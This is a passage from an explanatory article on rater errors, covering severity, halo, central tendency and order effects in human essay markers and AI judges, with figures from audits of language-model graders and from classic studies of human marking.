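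Two raters can agree closely even though both are severe. The Council of Europe guide analyses an earlier sitting of the same test, in which two raters gave identical levels to 60% of the 20 essays they shared, and their scores correlated at 0.84. They were the two most severe of the 18 raters. One of them also shared 21 essays with a lenient colleague, and they gave the same level to only 24% of those essays. The lenient colleague gave the higher level in every disagreement.

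### An audit of 12 AI judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, treated AI judges as examiners and measured their severity in the same way. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The 12 judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. They scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, on five competencies worth up to 200 points each. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays from four sets in a public collection. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, had become unavailable by then.

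Every judge scored every essay in its part of the study three times, which removes the problem of unequal batches. A human panel could not easily do this. Ranking the judges by their average scores gave the same order of severity as the Rasch model.

On the 1,000-point Portuguese scale, the judges' average scores covered 219 points. Half of the panel, including both ends of the range, looked like this:

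| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The 219 points come to about 44 for each of the five competencies, more than one 40-point step of the scale. Yet all 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose its judge by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which marked essays 147 points below the human scores. Kappa is affected by severity, but it wouldn't have clearly shown the problem either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same kappa and was 91 points more generous than Opus.

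The human scores in this part of the study are a weak reference. They come from websites that correct practice essays, and the collection has one set of scores per essay, with no record of who marked it or whether several people did. It is therefore unclear whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too harsh or the websites are too lenient. The 219-point spread compares the judges with one another, so this uncertainty doesn't affect it. Noise in the human scores also lowers the judges' correlations with them. Two trained raters scored each of the English essays. The best judge on each set correlated with one rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the two raters correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

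On each English set, the two human raters' average scores differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale's range, while those of the harshest and mildest judges were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven judges will naturally have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

Those two human raters may have been unusually well matched. On the German test, the model's estimates for the most severe and most lenient of 18 trained raters were 1.23 points apart on essays of equal quality, which is 41% of that scale's range. The English collection may also understate differences among people, because each of its two columns of human scores may combine several readers, whose individual severities would largely cancel out. The audit is therefore good evidence that AI judges differ greatly in severity, but weaker evidence that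 they differ more than trained people do.

On the English essays, every AI judge was harsher than the human raters on every set, and this changed many pass/fail results. On one set with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, essays that one human rater passed but the AI judge failed made up 11% to 86% of the whole set, depending on the judge, with a median of 66%. The figure was 4% when the other human rater took the judge's place.

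A judge's severity also changed with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge of the Portuguese essays but in the middle of the panel on the English ones. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, scored the English essays too low by an average of 19% of the score range. Rewording the rubric left the order of the judges nearly intact in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed it more in English (0.56). So the α in the model is best read as the severity of a particular judge with a particular prompt and scale.

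### What remains after removing severity

Differences in the judges' average severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays after adjusting for those differences. This disagreement would remain even if a school added each judge's average shortfall back to its scores.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found the same kind of disagreement outside essay scoring. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model to scores that 17 open-weight AI judges gave to 1,600 news summaries, and separately to scores from eight human raters. After adjusting for severity in both groups, the two estimates of summary quality correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they used only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, so part of the disagreement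 came from weaker raters in both groups.

Sunkavalli also asked whether severity distorts the choice of a judge. Developers often rank judges by their agreement with human scores, and a harsh judge might rank too low even if it distinguishes good essays from bad ones well. Sunkavalli used half of the Portuguese essays to estimate how far off each judge's scores were on each competency, then subtracted these amounts from the scores on the other half and recalculated the kappas and the ranking.

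Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 of kappa. Random corrections could produce reversals of up to about 0.107, so the test found no reliable effect. The result rules out large distortions of the ranking, but the test could not have detected an effect much smaller than 0.107. Several judges' kappas were within a few hundredths of each other, so severity could still affect which of them ranks higher.

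### Do AI judges avoid the ends of the scale?

A rater with central tendency scores weak essays too high and strong essays too low. The Portuguese scores seem to fit this pattern. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them.

However, regression to the mean can produce the same pattern without any central tendency. Some essays with very high human scores happened to get a generous marker, and a fresh rater will tend to score those lower. Likewise, some essays with very low scores were unlucky and will tend to score higher with a fresh rater.

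To avoid it, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and compared the judges with the other human rater, whose errors did not affect the sorting. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges still showed compression, meaning that their scores fell further below the human rater's as the essays got better. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which contains long narratives, the typical judge spread the scores out more than the human rater did.

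Severity may explain part of this. Averaging the published figures for the 11 judges shows that they were harshest on the two sets with compression, where they scored 31% and 24% of the range below the human raters. The shortfall was 14% on the set without compression and 8% on the narratives. On a scale from 1 to 6, a harsh judge can take three points off an essay worth 5 but only one point off an essay worth 2, so its scores will bunch near the bottom even if it has no preference for the middle. Four sets are too few to confirm this explanation, and it doesn't account for the reversal on the narratives.

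In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the four graded criteria clustered at the ends of the scale. It was also lenient overall, while the judges of the English essays were all severe. A language model had written both the conversations and the reference scores, so the errors are differences from another model's labels. The four-level scales may also have contributed to the clustering, because they had no midpoint for an undecided judge to choose. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that models could give most answers the same score, such as 3 out of 5.

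Whether and where scores bunch seems to depend on the judge, the scale and how harshly the judge scores that task. These results don't support a general rule that AI judges tend to give middle scores. A developer can check for bunching by comparing how often the judge and a human rater use each score on the same answers.

### Judges that had the official answer

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found almost no difference in severity between AI judges. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from chemistry to civics. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. These six configurations then graded all the answers, plus a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. For most questions, the judges had the official answer and a marking guide.

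Each of the six judges gave an average mark within 0.012 of the panel's average, on a scale where full marks are 1. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%, compared with 16.7% in the Portuguese audit. Six configurations of stronger models gave much the same marks. On questions with graded scales, the highest and lowest of the six marks for the same answer were typically about 0.09 apart, but no judge was consistently harsher than the others.

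Lin then removed parts of the guidance for 12 of the questions. Deleting the criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. The share of variance that reflected real differences between answers was 0.880 before and 0.888 after. Deleting the official answer as well reduced that share to 0.628 and raised the average mark by 0.074.

The loss varied by question. The judges still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions where a judge needed the official answer to check the response, the spread between answers shrank to about a third of its original size. The judges gave good and bad answers to these questions similar marks. Central tendency also bunches marks, but Lin's judges bunched theirs near the top of the scale.

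Essays were the exception throughout. Judges gave the six essays on each topic marks within 0.04 of one another, whether they had a guide with 26 score levels or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, since capable models wrote all of them, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. Lin had no human markers to check which explanation was right, so the study provides little evidence about severity in the kind of writing that Sunkavalli's judges scored.

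The two studies differ in other ways that could affect severity. Lin's judges were newer, came from only two model families and could reason before scoring. Sunkavalli limited replies to 100 tokens, too few for the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring. But Lin's deletions changed only the guidance, not the judges or answers, so they are good evidence that an official answer makes judges more consistent on questions that have one.

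### When severity should matter

A rater's severity can affect scores most when the rubric leaves the rater to decide how good is good enough. An official answer often settles that in advance, but a yes-or-no format may not. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of AI research assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash applied the same expert-written yes-or-no criteria and disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. In 452 of those, Gemini accepted what Claude rejected. They disagreed on 28% of the verdicts that called for critical analysis, but on only about 15% of the small number that called for a list.

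How much a judge's severity matters also depends on how the scores are used. If one judge scores every answer and is equally harsh on all of them, its severity doesn't change their order. It also has little effect on training that only compares answers to the same question, unless the judge is so harsh or lenient that they all get the same score. Severity matters when a developer sets a fixed pass mark, when different judges score different answers, or when someone compares this year's scores with last year's after the judge has changed.

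Even a single judge's severity may not affect every system equally. Gemini scored OpenAI's research assistant 0.151 higher than Claude did and Google's 0.118 higher, but xAI's only 0.039 higher. The gap between OpenAI's and xAI's systems therefore grew from 0.041 with Claude as the judge to 0.153 with Gemini. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the two judges agreed most often about xAI's system, the weakest of the three, and suggest that its failures were plain to both. The Rasch model predicts a similar pattern for essays, because a lenient rater raises scores most for work near a boundary and little for work that clearly falls short.

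## Halo: when one impression sets the score on every criterion

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike published an analysis of ratings that army officers had given to the men under them. The officers had been told to judge one quality at a time, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, but their ratings of different qualities were still correlated. *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, a 1920s textbook, reports that one rater's assessments of 137 aviation cadets had correlations of 0.64 between intelligence and character, 0.58 between intelligence and leadership, and 0.51 between intelligence and physique.

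An intelligent cadet may well be a better leader, but it is hard to see why he should have a much better physique. Thorndike also complained, in a line quoted in the encyclopedia article *Halo effect*, that the correlations were "too high and too even". For three other raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. If the raters had judged each quality on its own, some pairs of qualities should have correlated strongly and others hardly at all. In the halo effect, a rater's general opinion of a man pushes all his ratings in the same direction, which would make every pair correlate to a similar degree.

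### True and illusory halo

Scores on different criteria can correlate highly even when the rater doesn't have this fault. A pupil who reads a lot may have better ideas, a wider vocabulary and better grammar than a classmate who doesn't, and an accurate rater's scores will reflect that. Psychologists call this real correlation true halo. Illusory halo is the extra correlation that comes from the rater's general impression. If ideas and grammar really correlate at 0.5 in a class, and a teacher's scores for them correlate at 0.7, the teacher has added 0.2. But a researcher who has only the teacher's scores can't tell how much of the 0.7 the teacher added.

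Some researchers have avoided this problem by having people rate performances whose real qualities were known. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) showed people sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the qualities were correlated. The correlations in the ratings hardly changed, and only extreme differences between the tapes had a reliable effect. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found that the influence of raters' general impressions was unrelated to how strongly the qualities were really correlated. A high correlation in a set of ratings is therefore poor evidence of either kind of halo.

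One early proposal for correcting halo statistically was to remove each person's overall rating from the specific ratings and treat what remained as free of halo. Murphy objected in *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* that this also removes real differences, because people usually perform well overall by performing well on specific things. Balzer and Sulsky (1992) found in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* that researchers did not agree on a definition of halo. A year later, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt called in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* for a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had managed to separate true halo from illusory halo.

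### What residual correlations measure

Researchers who use the many-facet Rasch model look for halo in its residuals. A residual is the actual score minus the score that the model predicts. Here is how the residuals of a rater with a strong halo effect might look:

| | Ideas | Organisation | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A, predicted score | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Essay A, actual score | 4 | 4 | 4 |
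| Essay A, residual | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Essay B, predicted score | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Essay B, actual score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Essay B, residual | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

This rater scores essay A higher than the model predicts on every criterion, and essay B lower. Over many essays, the residuals for ideas, organisation and grammar will rise and fall together. The average correlation between them is the rater's residual halo. Because the predictions already account for the tendency of good essays to be good at everything, this statistic excludes much of the true halo that inflates ordinary correlations.

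The model doesn't remove all of the real correlation between criteria, because it gives each essay a single level of quality, and grammar and spelling may be more closely related than grammar and ideas. If so, even accurate raters would have correlated residuals for grammar and spelling. A rater who noticed merits that everyone else had missed would also have high residuals on several criteria at once.

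### Does an overall score influence the separate ones?

Some examinations require both an overall score and separate scores from the same rater, which gives a general impression an obvious way to spread. Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, tested whether the order matters. They used 257 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 8, which trained teachers scored on six-point scales. One group of 28 teachers gave the overall score first and then scored six traits. Another group of six scored the traits first. Three months later, five other teachers gave only overall scores and eight gave only trait scores. The average scores were:

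| | Overall score first | Traits first | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.77 | 3.00 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 2.89 | 3.22 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.70 | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| Voice | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.04 |
| Sentence fluency | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.65 |
| Word choice | 2.80 | 3.06 | 2.75 |
| Conventions (grammar, spelling and so on) | 2.90 | 2.93 | 2.90 |

Giving the overall score first made little difference to the average trait scores, so Singer and LeMahieu recommend that order when one rater has to give both kinds of score.

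However, averages can't show whether there was a halo effect. An overall impression might raise a weak grammar score on one essay and lower a strong one on another. The average would stay the same, but both essays would look more uniform than they were. Singer and LeMahieu recorded some of the teachers' thoughts about scoring, which suggest this could have happened. One teacher who gave the overall score first said it made her second-guess her later scores, and she had to remind herself that they "did not have to match".

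The teachers who scored the traits first gave higher scores on everything except conventions. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that these teachers looked for signs of accomplishment on each trait and gave pupils the benefit of the doubt, whereas scoring conventions mostly means finding errors. But the order of scoring can't easily explain the higher trait scores, because the teachers who gave only trait scores hadn't given an overall score beforehand either, and they averaged 0.34 lower on ideas than the traits-first group. With only six teachers in the traits-first group, it is plausible that they were simply more lenient scorers, though they would have had to be lenient on every trait except conventions.

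### Arena-Hard Auto: five criteria that agree too well

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for similar problems in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had put to chatbots. An AI judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's. In a single reply, it judges which answer is better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considers how much each criterion should matter for that question, and gives an overall verdict. All six judgements use a five-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. The prompt tells the judge not to mix the criteria.

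The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria, averaged over four judges, were above 0.93. True halo could account for much of this. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model that can barely write a coherent answer will do badly on nearly every criterion. The judges were also told in the prompt that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which encourages a correlation between those two. But when Feuer and colleagues ran a factor analysis on a newer set of models that didn't include OPT-125M, the criteria still overlapped heavily.

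Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the overall verdicts followed from the judge's own scores on the criteria. They fitted this regression:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The weights b₁ to b₅ are whatever values fit the verdicts best. The share of variance that the criteria explain is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their average)

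A second version adds the square of each criterion score and the product of each pair, in case a judge combines the criteria in a less simple way. The higher R² of the two is the judge's "schematic adherence". If the verdict were a fixed weighted sum of the criterion scores, it would be 1. The results without a reasoning step, on the set of models that included OPT-125M, were:

| Judge | Variance in verdicts left unexplained | Criterion scores that the software could not extract |
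|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 60% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 90% | 13.5% |

Letting a judge reason first reduced the unexplained share somewhat on the newer set of models, from 61% to 52% for QwQ and from 87% to 71% for DeepSeek. Missing scores may also have affected the results, because the software recorded each one as a tie. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a third of the safety scores were missing.

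Some of the unexplained variance may come from judges following the prompt. A sensible judge would give more weight to correctness for a programming question and more to style for a poem, so the same five scores could lead to different verdicts. A regression with one set of weights for all 500 questions counts that difference as error. But this seems unlikely to account for 90% of the variance, and only 26% was unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, which had the same instructions.

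Criteria can agree closely with one another and still fail to explain the verdict, possibly because the correlations compare rankings of whole models, while the regression uses individual verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise in single judgements. When Feuer and colleagues applied the regression to the benchmark's final rankings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. They conclude that the ranking method hides the judges' inconsistency.

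All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and AI companies have since released far stronger models, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current judges. But the regression works for any judge that gives both criterion scores and a verdict.

### Do AI judges show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli's audit of AI judges, which compared their severity on Portuguese and English essays, also measured their residual halo. Ordinary correlations were of little use because the human scores for the five Portuguese competencies correlated at 0.64 on average, within the judges' range of 0.48 to 0.79. Residual halo averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

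Sunkavalli had preregistered a comparison between this average and the residual halo of trained human raters. Because the Portuguese essays had no identified raters, the comparison used people who had scored two of the English sets, 7 and 8. Their residual halo averaged 0.148. The AI judges' average was 0.116 higher, just over the preregistered threshold of 0.10, so by that rule they showed more halo than people.

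But the two groups had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. After an independent reviewer raised this problem, Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and then fitted one model to all the scores for each set. The result reversed:

| Residual halo | Human raters, analysed alone | Human raters, analysed with the judges | AI judges, median and range |
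|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) |

No judge had more residual halo than the more affected of the two human raters on either set. The second comparison is better than the first because the essays and traits are the same, but even this result is uncertain. The human scores were identical in the two analyses, yet the human raters' residual halo on set 7 went from almost nothing to about 0.4.

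A likely reason is that the model estimates each essay's quality from all its scores. With only two raters, if one overrates an essay on every trait, the estimated quality rises too, which hides much of the error. With 11 AI judges in the analysis, the estimate mostly reflects their scores. Anything in an essay that affects both human raters' scores but not the judges' will then look like human halo, while an impression that all the judges share will look like quality. The joint analysis may therefore favour the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that the second check might never have happened if the first had found no excess halo.

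### One call per criterion

The usual advice for reducing halo among human raters is to separate the judgements in time. *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a chapter for students of workplace psychology, suggests that supervisors rate attendance on one day and dependability on the next. An AI judge can separate the judgements more completely by scoring each criterion in its own call, without its other scores in the prompt.

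The method multiplies the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch's software uses it by default, so three judges and a rubric of 14 criteria require 42 calls per answer. The software runs the calls in parallel and reuses the shared part of the prompt to limit the extra time and cost.

Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score the five competencies in separate calls on 125 of the Portuguese essays. This reduced the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after the preregistered work.

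The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the separate scores were more accurate. In a single call, random generosity can raise all five scores together. In separate calls such errors are independent, which lowers the correlation even if the judge's general impression is just as strong. If these errors doubled the variance of the residuals, that alone would reduce a correlation of 0.31 to about 0.16. That would be a lot of extra noise, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. A more direct test would check whether separate calls bring each score closer to careful human scores on the same criterion.

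In a different test, Feuer and colleagues had judges assess correctness, conciseness and style one at a time instead of all together. The scores changed greatly, but the models stayed in much the same order. They conclude that asking for all the scores at once did not cause the problems they had found. However, models ranging from OPT-125M to GPT-4 would probably come out in a similar order on most criteria even if the judge had no halo effect.

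The two results are compatible, because Sunkavalli measured how a judge's scores for a single essay move together, while Feuer and colleagues measured the order of whole models. Separate calls could make an essay's scores much less tied to each other without changing how the models rank. They also can't prevent every kind of halo, because a judge asked only about grammar still reads the whole essay, and a brilliant argument may make the grammar seem better than it is. Thorndike's raters also tried to consider one quality at a time, and their ratings still showed halo.

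### What a rubric loses when its criteria merge

Suppose a chatbot's advice on removing a tick is clear and well organised but wrongly recommends petroleum jelly. On five-point scales, it deserves a 2 for accuracy, a 3 for completeness and a 5 for clarity. A judge with a strong halo effect gives it a 4 for all three. The developer can't tell from these scores that accuracy is the main problem.

Changing the weights won't help either. With equal weights, the deserved average is 3.3. If the developer triples the weight of accuracy, the deserved average falls to (3 × 2 + 3 + 5) ÷ 5 = 2.8. The judge's average is 4 in both cases, because any weighted average of identical scores is that same score. Making safety count more than style therefore has no effect if the judge always gives the two criteria the same score.

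A general impression also makes the total less reliable than the number of criteria suggests. If the residuals are errors of equal size that correlate at r, then averaging k criteria reduces the error only as much as this number of independent ones would:

effective number of criteria = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

When the six judges in Sunkavalli's test scored five competencies in one call, the median correlation between the scores was 0.31, so the five scores were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. With separate calls, the correlation was 0.16 and the equivalent was about 3.0.

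Coefficient alpha, the usual check of internal consistency, rises as criteria correlate more strongly with one another, so a rubric looks better as its criteria merge. For five criteria that all correlate at 0.93, alpha is 5 × 0.93 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.93), or about 0.99, which would normally count as excellent. Feuer and colleagues therefore combine alpha with measures of whether the criteria can be told apart.

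Distinct scores also help identify what to improve, which an overall score alone would not do. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's experiments, a small model reviewed ten scientific papers, and a judge checked the reviews against ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47 out of 1. A second model then rewrote the instruction using a list of the criteria the reviews had failed, and the score rose to 0.85.

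When the qualities really go together, a judge that relies on a general impression will be roughly right about most answers. It will fail on uneven ones, such as a fluent answer with a dangerous mistake. A developer can test for this by writing answers that are good in one way and bad in another. Rao and Callison-Burch included such conflicts in their 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, some of which are factually wrong but naturally written. As with Murphy and Reynolds's videotapes, the test's designer decides which qualities go together, so there is no need to estimate true halo from the judge's own scores.

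## How the order of essays and answers changes scores

A rater's impression of one essay can also affect the score of the next. Suppose an essay deserves 4 out of 6 and a teacher reads it straight after five others. In a contrast effect, the essay looks worse after good work and better after poor work. In assimilation, its score moves towards the scores that came before. The two errors push the score in opposite directions:

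| Five essays read just before | Score with contrast | Score with assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| All worth 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Mixed, averaging 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All worth 2 | 5 | 3 |

### Contrast in experiments

Hales and Tokar (1975) had student teachers mark two average essays after marking either five good essays or five poor ones. The average essays got significantly lower marks after the good essays, according to Meadows and Billington, who reviewed the research on marking for a British exam board. Hughes, Keeling and Tuck (1980) found that this contrast affected the marks of average essays more than those of good or poor ones, perhaps because markers are less sure what mark an average essay deserves.

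An experiment with only those two conditions can't show whether the good essays lowered the mark, the poor essays raised it, or both. Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) therefore added one group that rated the target essay by itself and another that rated it after a set of essays of mixed quality. The ratings again depended on the quality of the earlier essays. Spear later tested practising teachers on genuine science reports, where she expected comparison to affect marks less than it does with essays. Good reports still got higher marks after weaker ones, and poor reports got lower marks after better ones. The effect was larger after two contrasting reports than after one.

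Contrast seems to change a rater's judgement itself, not only the score they give. Yeates, Cardell and colleagues (2015), in *Relatively speaking*, found contrast effects in medical assessors' written feedback as well as in their scores.

Hughes and his colleagues spent several years looking for a way to prevent the contrast effect. Analytic scoring was as susceptible to it as holistic scoring. Warning the markers didn't help, nor did having them sort the essays by quality before rereading and grading them. In 1984 Hughes and Keeling gave markers model essays to consult, and the effect persisted. The evidence is mixed on whether it wears off with practice. In one of the 1980 experiments it tended to disappear after a number of essays, but in another it was just as strong when the block of good or poor essays came late in the series.

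### Assimilation in real examinations

Attali (2011) found the opposite effect among professional raters on a large standardised test. They tended to give scores close to the ones they had just given, and the effect was smaller when more time passed between two ratings.

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017), which describes Attali's results, also found assimilation in a Chinese university entrance examination. Over five days, 88 experienced raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 short English essays, which a computer distributed at random. The researchers counted how many of a rater's previous nine scores were high (at least 16 out of 20). They adjusted for the student's scores on the rest of the test and for the rater's overall severity.

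An essay that followed nine high scores got 1.79 points more than one that followed none, which is 40% of a standard deviation, but such runs were very rare. In a more ordinary comparison, an essay that followed four high scores got 0.59 points more than an essay that followed only one, or 13% of a standard deviation. Even this difference is worrying in an examination where one or two points can decide whether a student goes to university.

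The size of the effect varied a great deal among the 88 raters. For the most affected, the difference between nine high scores and none was about 4.5 points, while seven raters showed no reliable effect. Experienced raters were less susceptible, and those who often disagreed with their colleagues were more susceptible.

### Why experiments and examinations disagree

Most of the experiments used inexperienced raters, who marked a few essays after a block chosen to be unusually good or bad. Examination raters mark hundreds of similar essays on the same topic, often while tired. Attali argued that professionals in this position work almost automatically, and *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* adds that they may lack the energy or motivation to compare one essay with another. This can't be the full explanation, because Ramineni (2008) used a similar method on data from the United States medical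 licensing examination and found a contrast effect.

Experiments and studies of examination records also measure different things. An experimenter chooses the earlier essays, so any effect must come from those essays. A researcher with examination records usually has only the earlier scores, which also depend on the rater's mood. A rater who is generous for an hour will give several high scores in a row, even if none of them influences the next. Adjusting for her average severity doesn't remove this pattern, because the average includes her strict hours too. Some of the assimilation in examination data may therefore come from temporary changes in severity, which could even hide a contrast effect. Attali's finding about time between ratings fits either explanation, since moods also change with time.

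One way to separate them is to use the quality of the previous performance instead of its score. Mignemi and colleagues do this with a version of the many-facet Rasch model in which each rater's severity towards one person can depend on the estimated ability of the person rated just before. The model estimates that ability from everyone's ratings.

### Lower grades at the end of the pile

An essay's position in the grading order can affect its score, even if the essays next to it don't. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed eight years of records from Canvas, an online system for managing university courses. After cleaning, their main sample had about 10 million human-graded submissions from one university. The 50th to 60th submissions a grader marked scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, after adjusting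 for the students' previous results and background. Comments on the later submissions were also more negative and less polite.

Students whose work was graded later were more likely to ask for a regrade, even when the researchers compared students with the same score. That suggests the lower scores came from less accurate grading rather than from graders getting better at finding mistakes.

Canvas sorts submissions by surname unless the grader changes the setting. When graders followed that order, they graded students whose surnames began with A 8th on average, and those with Z 40th. UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), an account from the University of Michigan's School of Information, reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between the two ends of the alphabet. Compared with random order, students with surnames from A to E scored 0.3 points higher, and those near the end of the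 alphabet scored 0.3 lower.

About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, and in their classes students at the end of the alphabet had the advantage. This is the best evidence that grading order caused the gap, since a real difference between students with early and late surnames would have favored the same students in either order. Later submissions also got lower grades when graders followed no alphabetical order, but those graders chose their own order and may have graded the promising work first.

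The researchers suspect that fatigue caused the Canvas decline. Other evaluators, however, have become more generous with time. *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* reports that judges on a television dance competition gave higher ratings over 20 seasons, professors gave higher grades when they taught a course again, and readers gave randomly ordered short stories higher ratings over two weeks. These changes took weeks or years, while the Canvas decline happened within a single assignment, so a grader could well become harsher during an evening and more lenient over a career. Professional examiners may be steadier than either group. Meadows and Billington cite a 2000 study of British school examinations in which Morrissy found no change in severity over the marking period.

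### Batches of answers

Teachers can be influenced by the essay they just read, and they can tire as they work through a pile. Neither problem affects an AI judge if the developer sends each response in a separate call that includes nothing from earlier calls. Order becomes a problem again when one prompt contains several items.

Developers often put many answers in one prompt to avoid repeating the instructions, and they may also want the judge to compare the answers. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, tested how this affects the verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read the same 30 research proposals in 200 different random orders, accepting or rejecting them one after another.

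Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance. Some of this gap would appear even if earlier verdicts didn't influence later ones. Every batch contained all 30 proposals, so once a good one had appeared, the rest were slightly worse on average. But with 30 proposals, this effect can explain at most 3.4 of the 6.4 percentage points.

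Li and Ding also fitted a model that takes the quality of each proposal into account. In its simplest form, it is

chance of acceptance = σ(θ + β × previous verdict + γ × first place + u)

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and θ is the quality of the proposal. The previous verdict is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. "First place" is 1 for the proposal that opens the batch and 0 for the others, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. The estimate of β was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made a judge less likely to accept the next. For Claude, the two verdicts before the previous one also had an effect.

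This looks like contrast, but it could also come from a judge that tries to balance acceptances and rejections, whatever the proposals are like. Either way, a proposal's chances of acceptance depended partly on the proposals judged near it.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Some systems have a judge score a text, send it back for revision and score it again. If the first score stays in the prompt, it may influence the second. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* with eight judges and 20 fairly good texts, on a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the unchanged text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

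Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition than with no such information. Six of the eight show how much the effect varied:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
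| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The last two changes in the pass rate are within the margin of error. The effect was weakest when the judges reviewed code, perhaps because they can check more of it themselves.

The new scores moved toward the earlier ones, as in assimilation, but the judges may not have been averaging their own view with the old score. Seeing a failing score greatly changed the probabilities that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible score, but the exact value of the failing score made little difference. The judge may have taken the earlier failure as a sign that something was wrong with the text. That would be reasonable if the score were real, and nothing in the prompt revealed that it was random. All the earlier scores were failing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would have raised the new one.

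This could also explain why Li and Ding found a contrast effect. In their batches, the earlier verdict was about a different proposal and gave the judge something to compare with. Here it was about the same text, so the judge could use it as evidence about that text.

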